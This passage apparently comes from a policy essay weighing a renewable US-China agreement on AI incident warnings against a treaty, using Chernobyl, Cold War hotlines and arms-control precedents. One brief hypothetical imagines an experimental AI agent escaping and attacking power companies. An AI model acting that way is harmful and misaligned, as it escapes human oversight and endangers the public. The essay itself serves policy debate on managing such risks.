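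On these figures, the treaty would have to reduce risk at least two and a half times as much per year as the renewable agreement to be the better choice. If its chance of approval were 60%, it would be in force for more than five years on average and would clearly be better. So the choice depends mostly on the Senate, whose view could change quickly after a disaster. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Washington and Beijing could sign the renewable agreement now and keep a draft treaty ready.

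Chernobyl also shows the weakness of relying on countries to report their own accidents. Soviet officials did not tell other countries for almost three days, until radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. An AI accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace that outsiders can detect. The renewable agreement would be most useful when staying silent would be dangerous for the country that caused the incident. If an experimental Chinese agent escaped and began attacking American power companies, Beijing would have a strong reason to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. It would have much less reason to report an embarrassing failure that outsiders had not noticed.

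An honest warning can fail if it doesn't reach the right person. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket launch, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The US-China channel still had no publicly named staff in mid-November 2026. Asia Society argues that both countries need institutions that can define risk thresholds in the same terms and speak with authority.

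### Whether thin agreements are worth having

An agreement weak enough to avoid backlash may do little to reduce danger. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspection body, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Attempts to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol.

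Communication lines can also be least reliable during the crises they exist for. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that China left the two countries' defence telephone link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Beijing treated contact as a favour it could withdraw.

Other thin agreements have been more useful, and some have grown. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recommends learning from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East, and in 1971 promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no limits on any chemical, but governments added limits in 1987 and tightened them repeatedly. The alarming discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica helped,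 and so did companies that could sell substitutes. Frontier AI, like those chemicals, has few producers, but none has a safer substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

A short agreement may also be enforced by means it doesn't mention. Koremenos (2011) argues that governments sometimes leave out punishments deliberately. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provisions for punishing a member that cheats, while the coffee agreements had detailed ones. The United States and China could likewise punish a false report with trade measures, even if their AI agreement didn't mention them.

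Several supporters of the U.S.-China AI dialogue hope that it will grow. Singer sees talks between the two countries as the foundation for wider cooperation, and the Center for American Progress hopes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that modest steps will make room for the two governments to keep AI under human control. Sceptics fear this growth. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talking to Beijing but warns against drifting towards enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks.

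Supporters who openly praise a limited agreement for what it might become give opponents more to attack. One answer is a clause requiring new domestic approval for every added duty. This would slow the agreement's growth and give opponents another chance to stop each step, but it would also let officials say truthfully that signing an agreement on incident warnings commits the country to nothing else.
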